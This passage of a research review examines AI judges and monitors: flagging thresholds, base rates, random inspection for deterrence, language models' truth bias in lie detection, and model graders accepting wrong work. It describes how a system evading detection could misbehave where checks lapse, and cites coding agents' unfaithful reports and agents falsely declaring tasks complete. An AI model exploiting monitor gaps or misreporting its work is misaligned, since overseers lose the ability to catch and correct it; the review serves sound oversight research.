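If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the judge should flag anything more likely to be harmful than not. If a miss is 500 times as bad, the judge should flag anything with a probability of harm above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

How much evidence that takes depends on the base rate. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the odds of harm start at 1 to 999 and have to reach 1 to 500. Very weak evidence is enough, because it only has to be twice as likely if the action is harmful as if it is harmless. An unexplained network connection might be enough if harmful actions involve one twice as often as harmless ones do.

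With no evidence either way, the same judge should accept by default, though only just, because the 0.1% base rate is below the 0.2% threshold. If the base rate doubled to 1 in 500, the judge should check every action it had no specific reason to trust. This example quantifies Levine's advice to trust people where honesty is common and being fooled does little harm.

By this standard, a judge over-accepts when it passes items whose probability of being bad, given the available evidence, is above C / (C + M).

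By this rule, the flags of the monitor in the example are worth acting on if a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, because acting on all 208 stops 8 harmful actions at the expense of 200 false alarms. If a miss is more than about 4,900 times as bad, the unflagged actions are worth checking too, since 2 of the 9,792 are harmful. It therefore makes sense to accept every action below the first ratio, follow the monitor's verdicts between the two, and check every action above the second.

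Unfaithful claims are common in coding agents' reports, appearing in 37.24% of Yang and colleagues' sample. At that rate, a reader with no other evidence should accept a report unchecked only if a needless check is at least 59% as bad as missing an unfaithful claim. A reader worried only about severe overselling, which occurred in 1.8% of sessions, should accept reports by default unless a miss is more than about 55 times as bad as a needless check.

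The rule simplifies most real decisions by assuming that a flag always prevents the harm, that correct verdicts have no downside and that every false alarm is equally harmful. False alarms can also do less visible harm. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) lists investigations of innocent staff, lower morale and the loss of valuable employees. It also warns that people who trust an imperfect screen may relax other precautions, so using the screen can do harm even when it raises no false alarms.

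Reviewers may also have too little time to follow the rule. If they can check only 50 of 208 flags, they need the monitor to rank actions by risk so they can start with the riskiest. Another approach is to vary the response to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is costly, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

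### Why a balanced test misleads

Researchers often test judges on sets in which half the items are bad. This is a sensible way to measure how well a judge handles each kind of item, because a random sample of 1,000 real actions might contain only one harmful one. But the other figures from such a test can mislead if someone uses them to predict how the judge will perform in real use. The table shows the example monitor in both settings, with the same two error rates.

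| | Test set, half harmful | In use, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless actions flagged | 2% | 2% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 98% |
| Flags that are right | 98% | 4% |
| Unflagged actions that are harmful | 17% | 0.02% |

The judge's overall accuracy is higher in use than in the test, but a much smaller share of its flags are correct. A developer who saw only the test results would underestimate how often the judge is right about unflagged actions and greatly overestimate how often it is right about flagged ones.

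The National Research Council made the same comparison for a polygraph test that catches half of all liars. If half of the criminal suspects tested are guilty, a suspect who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive. If 1 in 1,000 employees tested is deceptive, an employee who fails has a 0.4% chance of being deceptive. The council found that the number of innocent people who fail for each liar caught depends far more on the base rate than on the test's accuracy or threshold. It concluded that anyone who thinks the polygraph works well enough in criminal investigations should not assume that it is suitable for screening.

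A threshold chosen on a balanced test can also be wrong in use. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and half the items are bad, the judge should reject an item whenever the evidence favours "bad" at all. If only 1 item in 1,000 is bad, the evidence has to favour "bad" by more than 999 to 1, so a judge tuned on the balanced set would reject far too many items. Where misses do much more harm than false alarms, it could instead reject too few, because the balanced test also ignores how harmful each error is.

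Small tests also cannot measure low false-alarm rates. If a monitor flags none of the 100 harmless items in a test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, because a monitor with that rate would flag none of them about 5% of the time. In the 10,000-action example, a 3% rate would mean about 300 false alarms. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a test would need about 3,000 harmless items and no false alarms.

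All of this holds only if the judge's error rates are the same in real use as in the test, and they may not be. Bad items that researchers plant can be easier or harder to spot than real ones. For strategic deception by AI systems, Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own. Without such labels, nobody can measure the truth accuracy and lie accuracy that the formulas need, even in a test.

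### When the base rate can change

Bayes' rule needs a base rate, which can be estimated from the agent's past actions. If an agent has taken 1,000 actions and all were harmless, its rate of harmful actions is probably below 0.3%, by the same calculation as for the false alarms. That bound is still above the 0.2% threshold in the earlier example, so justifying acceptance by default would take about 1,500 actions, all harmless.

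But this reasoning works only if the next action comes from the same process as the earlier ones, which isn't true of a new model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measured how often models in the Llama and Qwen families gave deceptive responses. The rate was around 80% for the smallest models and below 20% for the largest, partly because small models tend to make up content. The measured rate also depended on the judge's instructions. For one Llama model, it was 23.5% with one set of instructions and 30.0% with another. A base rate measured on an earlier model, or with a different judge, could easily be wrong by enough to change which default is right.

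New tasks cause a similar problem. An agent may have made thousands of harmless edits to text files before a user first gives it access to a company's database. Its record helps predict how it will edit text files, but is much less useful for predicting what it will do with the database.

The assumption fails more seriously if the system can adjust its behaviour to the judge. If the judge stops checking a certain kind of action because the system has always behaved well there, a system trying to avoid detection would have most to gain by misbehaving in exactly those cases. Its record of good behaviour could then be accurate but give no protection. The system could also save its misbehaviour for unusually damaging actions, so the average harm from past errors would be a poor guide to the harm from future ones.

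In that situation the judge has to consider what the system stands to gain. Suppose that the judge inspects a random share s of actions and always recognises a harmful one when it inspects it. The system gains G from a harmful action that goes unnoticed and loses P if the judge catches it. Misbehaving pays on average when (1 − s)G is greater than sP, so to deter it the judge has to inspect a share of at least

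s = G / (G + P)

The judge has to inspect half of all actions if the gain and the loss are equal, and a tenth if the loss is nine times the gain. The formula does not include the system's past rate of misbehaviour. A perfect record might be the result of the inspections, so stopping them because of it could be a mistake.

The National Research Council similarly suggests that a polygraph test that catches few spies may still deter some people from breaking the rules, particularly if they don't know how strict it is. Fienberg adds that deterrence works only while people believe the test is accurate. The committee's example of 10,000 employees assumes that none of the 10 spies uses countermeasures. A spy who had learned to beat the test would lower the catch rate, however well the agency knew the base rate.

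Deterrence doesn't reduce honest mistakes, since an agent gains nothing by misreading a test result. Past error rates remain a reasonable guide to how often such mistakes will happen, as long as the model and the tasks stay much the same. A judge that cannot tell mistakes from deliberate faults may therefore need to use a threshold based on past errors for ordinary work, and random inspection, regardless of the record, wherever a deliberate fault would do serious damage.

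## Do language models believe human speakers more than people do?

In the first experiments on this question, language models judged nearly every human speaker honest, far more speakers than people did. In later experiments, some models from 2025 still accepted nine statements in ten, while others accepted no more than people did. One Google model judged most speakers honest when they talked about their friends, but fewer than a quarter of those questioned about cheating.

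### The first comparison with people

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from chatbots built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's LaMDA. People judged 59% to 64% of messages honest, depending on the wording of the question, and the models judged 67% to 99% honest. Barkett and colleagues reproduce the detailed results, averaged across the three models.

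| Question | Judge | Judged honest | Truth accuracy | Lie accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | People | 63.9% | 66.5% | 38.7% | 52.6% |
| Neutral | Models | 99.4% | 99.8% | 1.1% | 51.4% |
| States that half are lies | People | 59.3% | 59.4% | 40.7% | 50.1% |
| States that half are lies | Models | 66.7% | 78.0% | 44.7% | 61.3% |

When the question was neutral, the models caught about 1% of lies and people caught 39%. But people also disbelieved a third of the honest messages, so their overall accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than the models'.

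Telling the models that half the messages were lies greatly reduced their truth bias. They still had a stronger truth bias than people, but they were also more accurate, because they recognised many more of the honest messages and slightly more of the lies. Their threshold for judging a message honest (c) moved from about −2.6 to −0.5, while their ability to tell lies from honest messages (d′) rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6. The earlier figures are imprecise because the rates behind them are so close to 100%, but the change was clearly mostly in the threshold. Merely mentioning that a message might be deceptive had little effect, and the models still judged 97% of messages honest.

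Markowitz and Hancock also found that GPT-4 did not suspect deception when they didn't ask about it. Clare's experiment showed that people rarely do either, so the model was no more trusting than people in this respect.

### Eight models and 200 hotel reviews

In 2025, Barkett and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. They used 200 hotel reviews from a public collection, half of them invented, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Eight models judged every review under each of three prompts, for a total of 4,800 judgments. In the neutral prompt, the researchers asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. In the warning prompt, they said that the text might be deceptive or truthful and asked which it was. In the base-rate prompt, they said that half of the reviews were deceptive.

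They were mainly interested in reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. They paired one reasoning model with one ordinary model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They also tested two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the share of reviews each model judged honest.

| Model | Type | Neutral | Warning | Base rate | Average |
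|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Reasoning | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ordinary | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Reasoning | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.5% | 88.5% |
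| OpenAI GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary | 53.0% | 51.5% | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Barkett and colleagues report that the reasoning models in the three pairs judged 59% of reviews honest on average, compared with 71% for the ordinary models. They suggest that reasoning step by step makes a model less likely to assume that a review is honest.

The individual results give this idea little support. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the reasoning model was less trusting than its partner, but at DeepSeek it was more trusting under all three prompts. With the neutral prompt, R1 judged 92.5% of reviews honest and V3 judged 60% honest. The averages also leave out the two unpaired models. Including them reverses the order, with the four reasoning models at 66.6% and the four ordinary ones at 63.8%. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that reasoning causes the difference, and mention o4-mini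 as an exception.

Models with a low truth bias were not always accurate. With the neutral prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no bias toward judging statements true or false, but it was right only 55% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a clear truth bias with the same prompt, yet it was right 69.5% of the time, the highest accuracy of the eight models.

### Do the newer models trust more than people?

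Barkett and colleagues write that reasoning models have less truth bias than ordinary models, but that it is "still higher than human benchmarks". But their average for reasoning models, 59.3%, is near the bottom of the 59% to 64% range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people.

It is fairer to compare people and models on the same wording. When the question was neutral, people judged 63.9% of messages honest, and the three paired reasoning models averaged 72.2%. When the question stated that half the messages were lies, people judged 59.3% honest and these models averaged 56.7%. The models therefore believed more messages than people did with the neutral prompt, but slightly fewer with the base-rate prompt. There is no human figure for the warning prompt, which produced the lowest truth bias in both o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

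The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and R1 were well above the human figure under both prompts, while o3, V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were below it under both. The two Anthropic models were above it under the neutral prompt and below it under the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average was 44.8%, which Barkett and colleagues would count as a lie bias because it is below 50%.

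Small differences between the model and human figures mean little. With 200 reviews, sampling error alone can move a rate near 60% by about seven percentage points in either direction, so o3's 57.5% is not reliably lower than the human 63.9%. The people and the newer models also judged different sets of messages. Markowitz and Hancock used lies from other settings as well as hotel reviews, while Barkett and colleagues used only the reviews.

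Barkett and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in their set, to approximate the earlier findings, because the GPT-3.5 version that Markowitz and Hancock had tested was no longer available. The three earlier models averaged 99.4% under the neutral question, so none of them can have scored much lower. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 53%. The gap could come from the change of model, the narrower material or a difference in how the researchers ran the test. Whatever the cause, a truth-bias figure for one version of a model is a poor guide to the figure for the next version.

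### What warnings and base rates change

Comparing the three prompts tests whether making models more suspicious also makes them better judges. The next table averages Barkett and colleagues' results over all eight models.

| Prompt | Judged honest | Truth accuracy | Lie accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74.7% | 83.1% | 33.5% | 58.3% |
| Warning | 63.3% | 71.3% | 44.6% | 57.9% |
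| Base rate | 57.6% | 65.9% | 50.5% | 58.2% |

Both of the more pointed prompts made the models catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest writers. The gains and losses almost cancelled out. Levine and colleagues found the same pattern when they made people suspicious.

The averages hide opposite effects on individual models. Adding the one-sentence warning to the prompt raised o3's accuracy from 67% to 74.5%, the highest figure in the study, because o3 caught more lies and recognised almost as many honest reviews as before. The same warning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 69.5% to 59.5%. Claude caught 80% of lies, up from 53%, but recognised only 39% of honest reviews, down from 86%.

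The warning hardly changed some models' judgments. GPT-4.1 judged 94.5% of reviews honest without it and 93% with it, and o4-mini judged very slightly more reviews honest with it. Telling these two models the base rate worked better, raising the share of lies they caught from 10% to 27% for GPT-4.1 and from 7% to 32% for o4-mini. Accuracy on honest reviews fell a little for GPT-4.1 and moderately for o4-mini.

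Neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-3.5 Turbo took the stated base rate fully into account. GPT-4.1 was told that half the reviews were fake but still accepted 85% of them, so it must have been wrong about many. GPT-3.5 Turbo erred in the other direction under the same prompt. It rejected nearly four-fifths of the reviews and accepted honest and fake ones at almost the same rate (22% and 21%).

The prompts also differed in wording. The neutral prompt offered the answers "lying" and "telling the truth", while the other two used "deceptive" and "truthful", and only the base-rate prompt told the model to respond with one of those words. Some of the change could therefore come from the wording of the answers. A cleaner test would keep the answers the same and vary only the stated share of lies, for instance 10%, 50% and 90%, to see whether the models' acceptance rates change with it.

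### A model that expected lies

Markowitz and Levine found a strong lie bias in gemini-1.5-flash. Their 12 experiments used recordings of people and varied the topic, the recording length, the mix of honest and lying speakers, whether the model received video or only sound, and the persona the model was told to adopt. Higley puts the number of simulated judges at more than 19,000. All of them ran on the same model, so the averages are precise but may not apply to other models.

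The direction of the bias depended on the topic. When speakers described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of them honest, more than people did in Markowitz and Hancock's study. It was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. It judged more than three-quarters of the people interviewed about cheating to be lying.

In the experiment where the model caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths, it could tell the two apart about as well as people usually can (its d′ was about 0.21, and the human average is 0.24). However, its threshold for judging a statement true was much higher (its c was about +0.97, compared with −0.17 for people).

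Markowitz and Levine report that the model has a strong guilt bias when people deny wrongdoing. People also doubt denials more readily than confessions, so the model's bias may be an exaggerated form of a human one. Its judgments also vary by topic, which resembles Street's account of how people rely on what the situation suggests when evidence is weak. But unlike even Levine's most suspicious participants, the model showed a lie bias, and it did so without any special warning.

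Longer recordings did not improve accuracy, which was 42.7% for interviews averaging a little over two minutes, according to Cohen's news report on the experiments, *Can AI detect when a person is lying*. With a more lifelike mix of honest and lying speakers, accuracy fell to the 15.9% mentioned in the previous section. If nine in ten of those speakers were honest, for example, the model judged at most 18% of the honest ones truthful.

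According to Cohen, telling the Gemini model to act as an FBI analyst or a first-year college student changed how readily it judged speakers truthful, but did not meaningfully improve its accuracy. Background information made it more likely to judge speakers truthful in some cases and less likely in others, but seldom made it more accurate. Similar information helped human judges in Blair and Levine's experiments because they could check statements against it, whereas the model apparently used it more as a hint about whom to trust.

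### Judging the facts instead of the speaker

A model may also call a speaker honest because the claim sounds correct. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, designed a test that separates honesty from factual correctness. They asked people to write persuasive arguments about matters such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps, and recorded what each writer believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not it was factually right. Someone who argued that camels store water in their humps, and believed it, would be honest but mistaken.

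The researchers collected one such set in German and then two more, in German and English. For the later sets, they asked people about their beliefs before and after writing, in case the writing had changed their views. They ran several models on these texts and on four existing English collections of honest and deceptive writing.

With a simple prompt, all four of the smaller models tested (Mistral-7B, a small Llama model, Qwen-14B and GPT-4o-mini) labelled most of the belief-based texts as truthful. When prompted to reason step by step, the models caught more deceptive texts but mislabelled more honest ones, and the shift was largest in Mistral-7B. One step-by-step prompt produced a misleadingly high score of 0.73 (1 is perfect), mainly because the model called every text deceptive. Apart from that result, the best scores on the belief-based texts were between 0.53 and 0.57, while guessing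 would score about 0.5.

The reversal largely disappeared in larger models. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model leaned towards answering "truthful" under every type of prompt, including the step-by-step ones. They were not much more accurate than the small models. The results were similar in both languages.

This result complicates the idea that reasoning makes a model less trusting. It doesn't directly contradict Barkett and colleagues, because instructing a model to reason step by step is different from training it to reason. But R1 and o4-mini, which were trained to reason, were among the most trusting models in Barkett and colleagues' study. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) also found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that asking models for reasons did not consistently improve lie detection compared with asking only for a verdict.

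Velutharambath and colleagues then read the explanations that Mistral-7B gave for its errors. When it called a deceptive text truthful, its explanation was often that the claims were accurate, the tone was honest or the account was coherent. The most common explanation for calling an honest text deceptive was that the writer had misrepresented facts or science. In one case, a writer argued against their own belief that camels have to store water in their humps. The model found no deception and praised the writer for correcting a misconception, although the claim was false and insincere.

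A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. But if they are even roughly right, a high truth bias on such texts partly reflects how plausible the claims sound. The same model might then seem trusting of ordinary factual statements and suspicious of sincere people with odd beliefs. This explanation probably applies less to Barkett and colleagues' results, because hotel reviews have few facts that a model could check.

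### How good is the evidence in the messages?

Velutharambath and colleagues found almost no signs of deception in texts that people wrote against their own beliefs. Features that earlier studies had linked to lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns and less detail, had negligible correlations with deception. The classifiers that the researchers trained for the task also performed near chance.

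A truth bias on such material is real, but correcting it would not make the judge more accurate on a set split evenly between truths and lies, and would make it less accurate where most people are honest.

The hotel reviews have the opposite problem, because they contain clues that may have little to do with lying. The genuine reviews came from travel websites, while paid workers wrote the invented ones. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) warn in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* that this difference may exaggerate how well models detect lies. A detector could learn to recognise writing by paid workers instead. Nobody checked whether the reviewers on the travel websites were honest, either.

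Miah and colleagues found that accuracy depends on the material. They tested models on transcripts of courtroom testimony, statements about people the speaker liked or disliked, and the same collection of hotel reviews. The table gives accuracy from text alone. They gave GPT-4o a few labelled examples in its prompt and trained a small Llama model further on each type of material.

| Material | GPT-4o with examples | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
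|---|---|---|
| Courtroom testimony | 79.6% | 69.6% |
| Statements about people | 55.7% | 57.7% |
| Hotel reviews | 74.5% | 92.3% |

The small trained model classified 92% of the reviews correctly but did little better than chance on the statements about people. The gap between the two results should have been smaller if the model had learned general signs of lying. The courtroom figures come from only 121 clips, and the labels depend on trial outcomes, which do not show whether each statement was a lie.

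The reviews have also been public since 2011. Barkett and colleagues accept that they were probably in the models' training data. The researchers consider the effect too small to matter, but did not test this. The models' modest accuracy suggests that they weren't recalling the correct labels, since a model that did would have scored far above 75%. Familiarity with the wording could still have influenced how credible a review seemed.

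Better models may not solve the problem of weak evidence. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 automated text-based lie detectors and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, after adjusting for unbalanced datasets. Large language models were about 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simpler statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them without training them for the task. Accuracy was nearly five percentage points lower when researchers tested a detector on a different dataset from its training data. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

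In sets where nine in ten statements were of one kind, the detectors' estimated accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer. They failed to use the base rate, which can make a judge too suspicious when most statements are true and too trusting when most are lies.

Loconte and colleagues' literature search ended in March 2025, before OpenAI released o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. None of the experiments in this section measures truth bias in a model from 2026. The newest model tested is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, in *How large language models separate truth from lies by modeling the user*. It and GPT-4o each received 25 pairs of personal statements, one true and one invented, from a user they had interacted with before, and each picked out the true statement in 24 pairs. The result suggests that models can detect lies well when they know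 something about the speaker, although it comes from very few statements. The design cannot measure truth bias, though, because a judge that has to choose one statement from each pair always accepts half of them.

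## Do language models pass wrong work when they grade other models?

Most language models accept nearly all the correct work they grade, but they also accept a lot of wrong work. The best recent judges catch more errors than those of 2024, but they still miss many of the harder ones. On some tasks, models instead reject too much correct work. The judges in these experiments assess whether work is correct, not whether its author is honest.

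### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues started with 366 faulty Python programs that students had written for 69 school assignments. They had 14 models write comments explaining the mistakes, then had the same 14 models judge all the comments. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results. It had to list the student's mistakes before marking each comment valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, nearly 6,000 in all, and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Most of the invalid comments gave wrong advice, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

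Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. They also tended to miss the same errors. The 14 judges were unanimously right on 58% of the valid comments but only 2% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all of them, so voting could not have removed those comments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected the most invalid comments of any judge (53.5%) but also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Signal detection theory suggests that the difference was mainly a stricter threshold. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones has a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −1.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro has about the same d′ but a c of about −0.45, so it was less inclined to accept comments but no better at telling valid ones from invalid ones.

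Judges can also be too harsh overall. Experts found 92.8% of one model's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the lowest estimate was the furthest off. The judges gave no usable verdict on 9.7% of comments, often because they misquoted the comment or its line number.

### How a low base rate hides the errors

So few comments were invalid that a judge could miss most of them and still look accurate. The table compares a judge with rates of 96% and 25%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a judge that accepts everything.

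| Judge | Valid work accepted | Invalid work rejected | Accuracy with 7.5% invalid | Accuracy with 50% invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 50% |

When 7.5% of the comments are invalid, the judge that never rejects anything ranks first and the judge that catches the most errors ranks last. The order reverses when half the comments are invalid.

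The same effect can mislead a developer who uses a judge to measure how good a model is. If 92.5% of the model's work is valid, the typical judge accepts about 94% of it, which is close to the true share. If only half is valid, the judge still accepts about 86%.

One safeguard is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The typical judge agrees with the experts on 91% of comments, but a judge that accepted the same share at random would agree on 88%, so the typical judge's kappa is only about 0.24. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a common test in which judges choose the better of two answers. For every judge, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

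### Proofs, answers and facts

Mathematical proofs are a harder test, because a single false step can invalidate an argument that otherwise looks sound. In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Seven judge models then scored the same proofs.

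All seven models passed many of the proofs that the experts had failed, from 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro to 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, which passed 90.2% of all proofs. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly rejected the largest share of valid proofs, 12.3%, but still passed 39.6% of the flawed ones. The models were still lenient when the researchers asked for a plain pass or fail, so the scoring scale did not cause the leniency.

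Whether the models graded too high or too low depended on the branch of mathematics. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored about 0.15 lower than the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept work that leaves routine steps unstated, while the models penalise the omission.

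*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 48 olympiad solutions that had been correct until the researchers planted errors in them. The models marked each solution out of 7 and could see an official solution and a marking scheme. With one standard prompt, on average, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.15 marks too many, Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.81 too many and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.38 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few.

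Judges make similar mistakes on problems with a definite final answer. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a small model judge with a strict symbolic checker on 400 answers to mathematics problems. The two disagreed on 59, and each time the model accepted an answer that the checker rejected. Some of those answers may have been correct, since strict checkers reject some correct answers, but the study did find that such judges give credit for unfinished work. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

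*Judging the Judges* (2024) had already reported this tendency in GPT-4. It modeled judges as either applying the grading criteria or guessing. It estimated that GPT-4 applied the criteria 87% of the time and, when guessing, marked the answer correct 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased guesser.

There is less evidence on factual claims, and it shows milder leniency. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five recent judges with human experts. Four were lenient, by 2.0% to 6.6%, and GPT-5.4 was strict by 1.1%. Each judge's score typically differed from the experts' by at least 10 percentage points in either direction, so scattered errors were a bigger problem than leniency. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports results for a weak judge that checked answers against lists of criteria.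 It had 10.3% false acceptances and 6.8% false rejections on medical criteria, and 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones.

### Do newer judges reject more errors?

Newer judges reject more errors than older ones when they grade the same work. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers, of which 57% ended in failure. GPT-4o, from 2024, rejected 69.0% of the failures, while Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, rejected 87.7%. On a harder subset, made up mostly of runs on which human annotators had disagreed, GPT-4o rejected 17.2% of the failures and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 65.2%. The judges' typical mistake was to accept a failed run because the agent had declared the task complete.

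Part of the improvement comes from judges getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, in which judges choose between two answers to questions that have objectively correct solutions, so a general readiness to accept answers cannot affect the score. GPT-4o chose the correct answer on 66.7% of items and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%.

A high score on one task doesn't guarantee a high rejection rate on another. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), models judged edits to the code behind charts. GPT-5.2 rejected 69.6% of the bad results, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 64.0%, and three open models rejected between 28% and 55%.

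The models being graded are also improving, and their remaining errors are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

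A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which judges accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones levelled off at about 65%, however good the judges were at solving problems themselves. These judges were all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher. But a judge that improves no faster than the models it grades could still let through as many errors as before.

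### Judges that are too strict

Models can also reject far too much valid work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed its task. The programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. Even GPT-6 Astra, the top-ranked model overall, wrote checks that were too strict. The models did worst on tasks that required checking the final state of a system, where their programs accepted 27.7% of valid solutions on average. One likely reason is that a model writing such a program has to decide in advance what counts as success and may not foresee every valid solution.

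Models reading code directly can make the same kind of mistake. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) lists the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. Some models invented requirements or objected over extreme cases the task did not cover. Others treated slow code as wrong or reported off-by-one errors that did not exist.

Judges also reject more correct answers when the problems are difficult. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. If the judge's own solution is wrong, it may reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections they examined involved an error in the judge's own solution. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same study, judges wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

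The same model can grade too leniently or too strictly depending on what it is given. Ospanov and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on a further set of flawed, model-generated proofs. On average, it gave 1.54 marks too many when it had the official solution and marking scheme, and 3.40 too few when it didn't.

The same judge can make both errors. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), ordinary model judges missed flaws in invalid proofs and rejected valid proofs because of standard notation or gaps that weren't there. The test had only 21 proofs, but it shows that a more critical judge does not necessarily criticize real errors.

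### Other biases in model judges

Over-acceptance differs from the biases researchers most often study in model judges, such as favoring the first of two answers (position bias) or the longer one (length bias). Those biases affect which answer a judge prefers, while over-acceptance affects whether it considers an answer good enough. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, count a wrong verdict as bias only if something irrelevant to quality caused it, so by their definition failing to notice a false statement is an error rather than a bias. Position and length now have little effect on many judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though position bias ranged from negligible to severe. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that language-model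 judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. But a judge with little position bias can still accept a lot of wrong work. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest position bias of Norman and colleagues' judges, yet it accepted nearly half of the invalid comments in Jain and colleagues' study.

### What false acceptance does to training

Developers often train a model by having it write several answers to a question and rewarding those that a judge accepts. Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, and the judge accepts 96% of right answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones. The judge accepts 288 right answers and 525 wrong ones. So 81% of all answers are rewarded, and about 65% of the rewarded answers are wrong.

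The model can still learn something, because right answers earn a reward slightly more often. If each accepted answer earns 1 point, a right answer earns 0.96 on average and a wrong one 0.75. Common training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so any reward that all answers receive cancels out, leaving the gap of 0.21. The gap would be 1 with a perfect judge and 0 with a judge that accepted everything. Gupta and Joshi explain that this gap scales the training signal if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

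The table shows the gap for several judges. The acceptance rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the share of all proofs each model passed. AceMath-7B-RM is a strict judge from Gupta and Joshi's survey that was trained to score mathematics answers.

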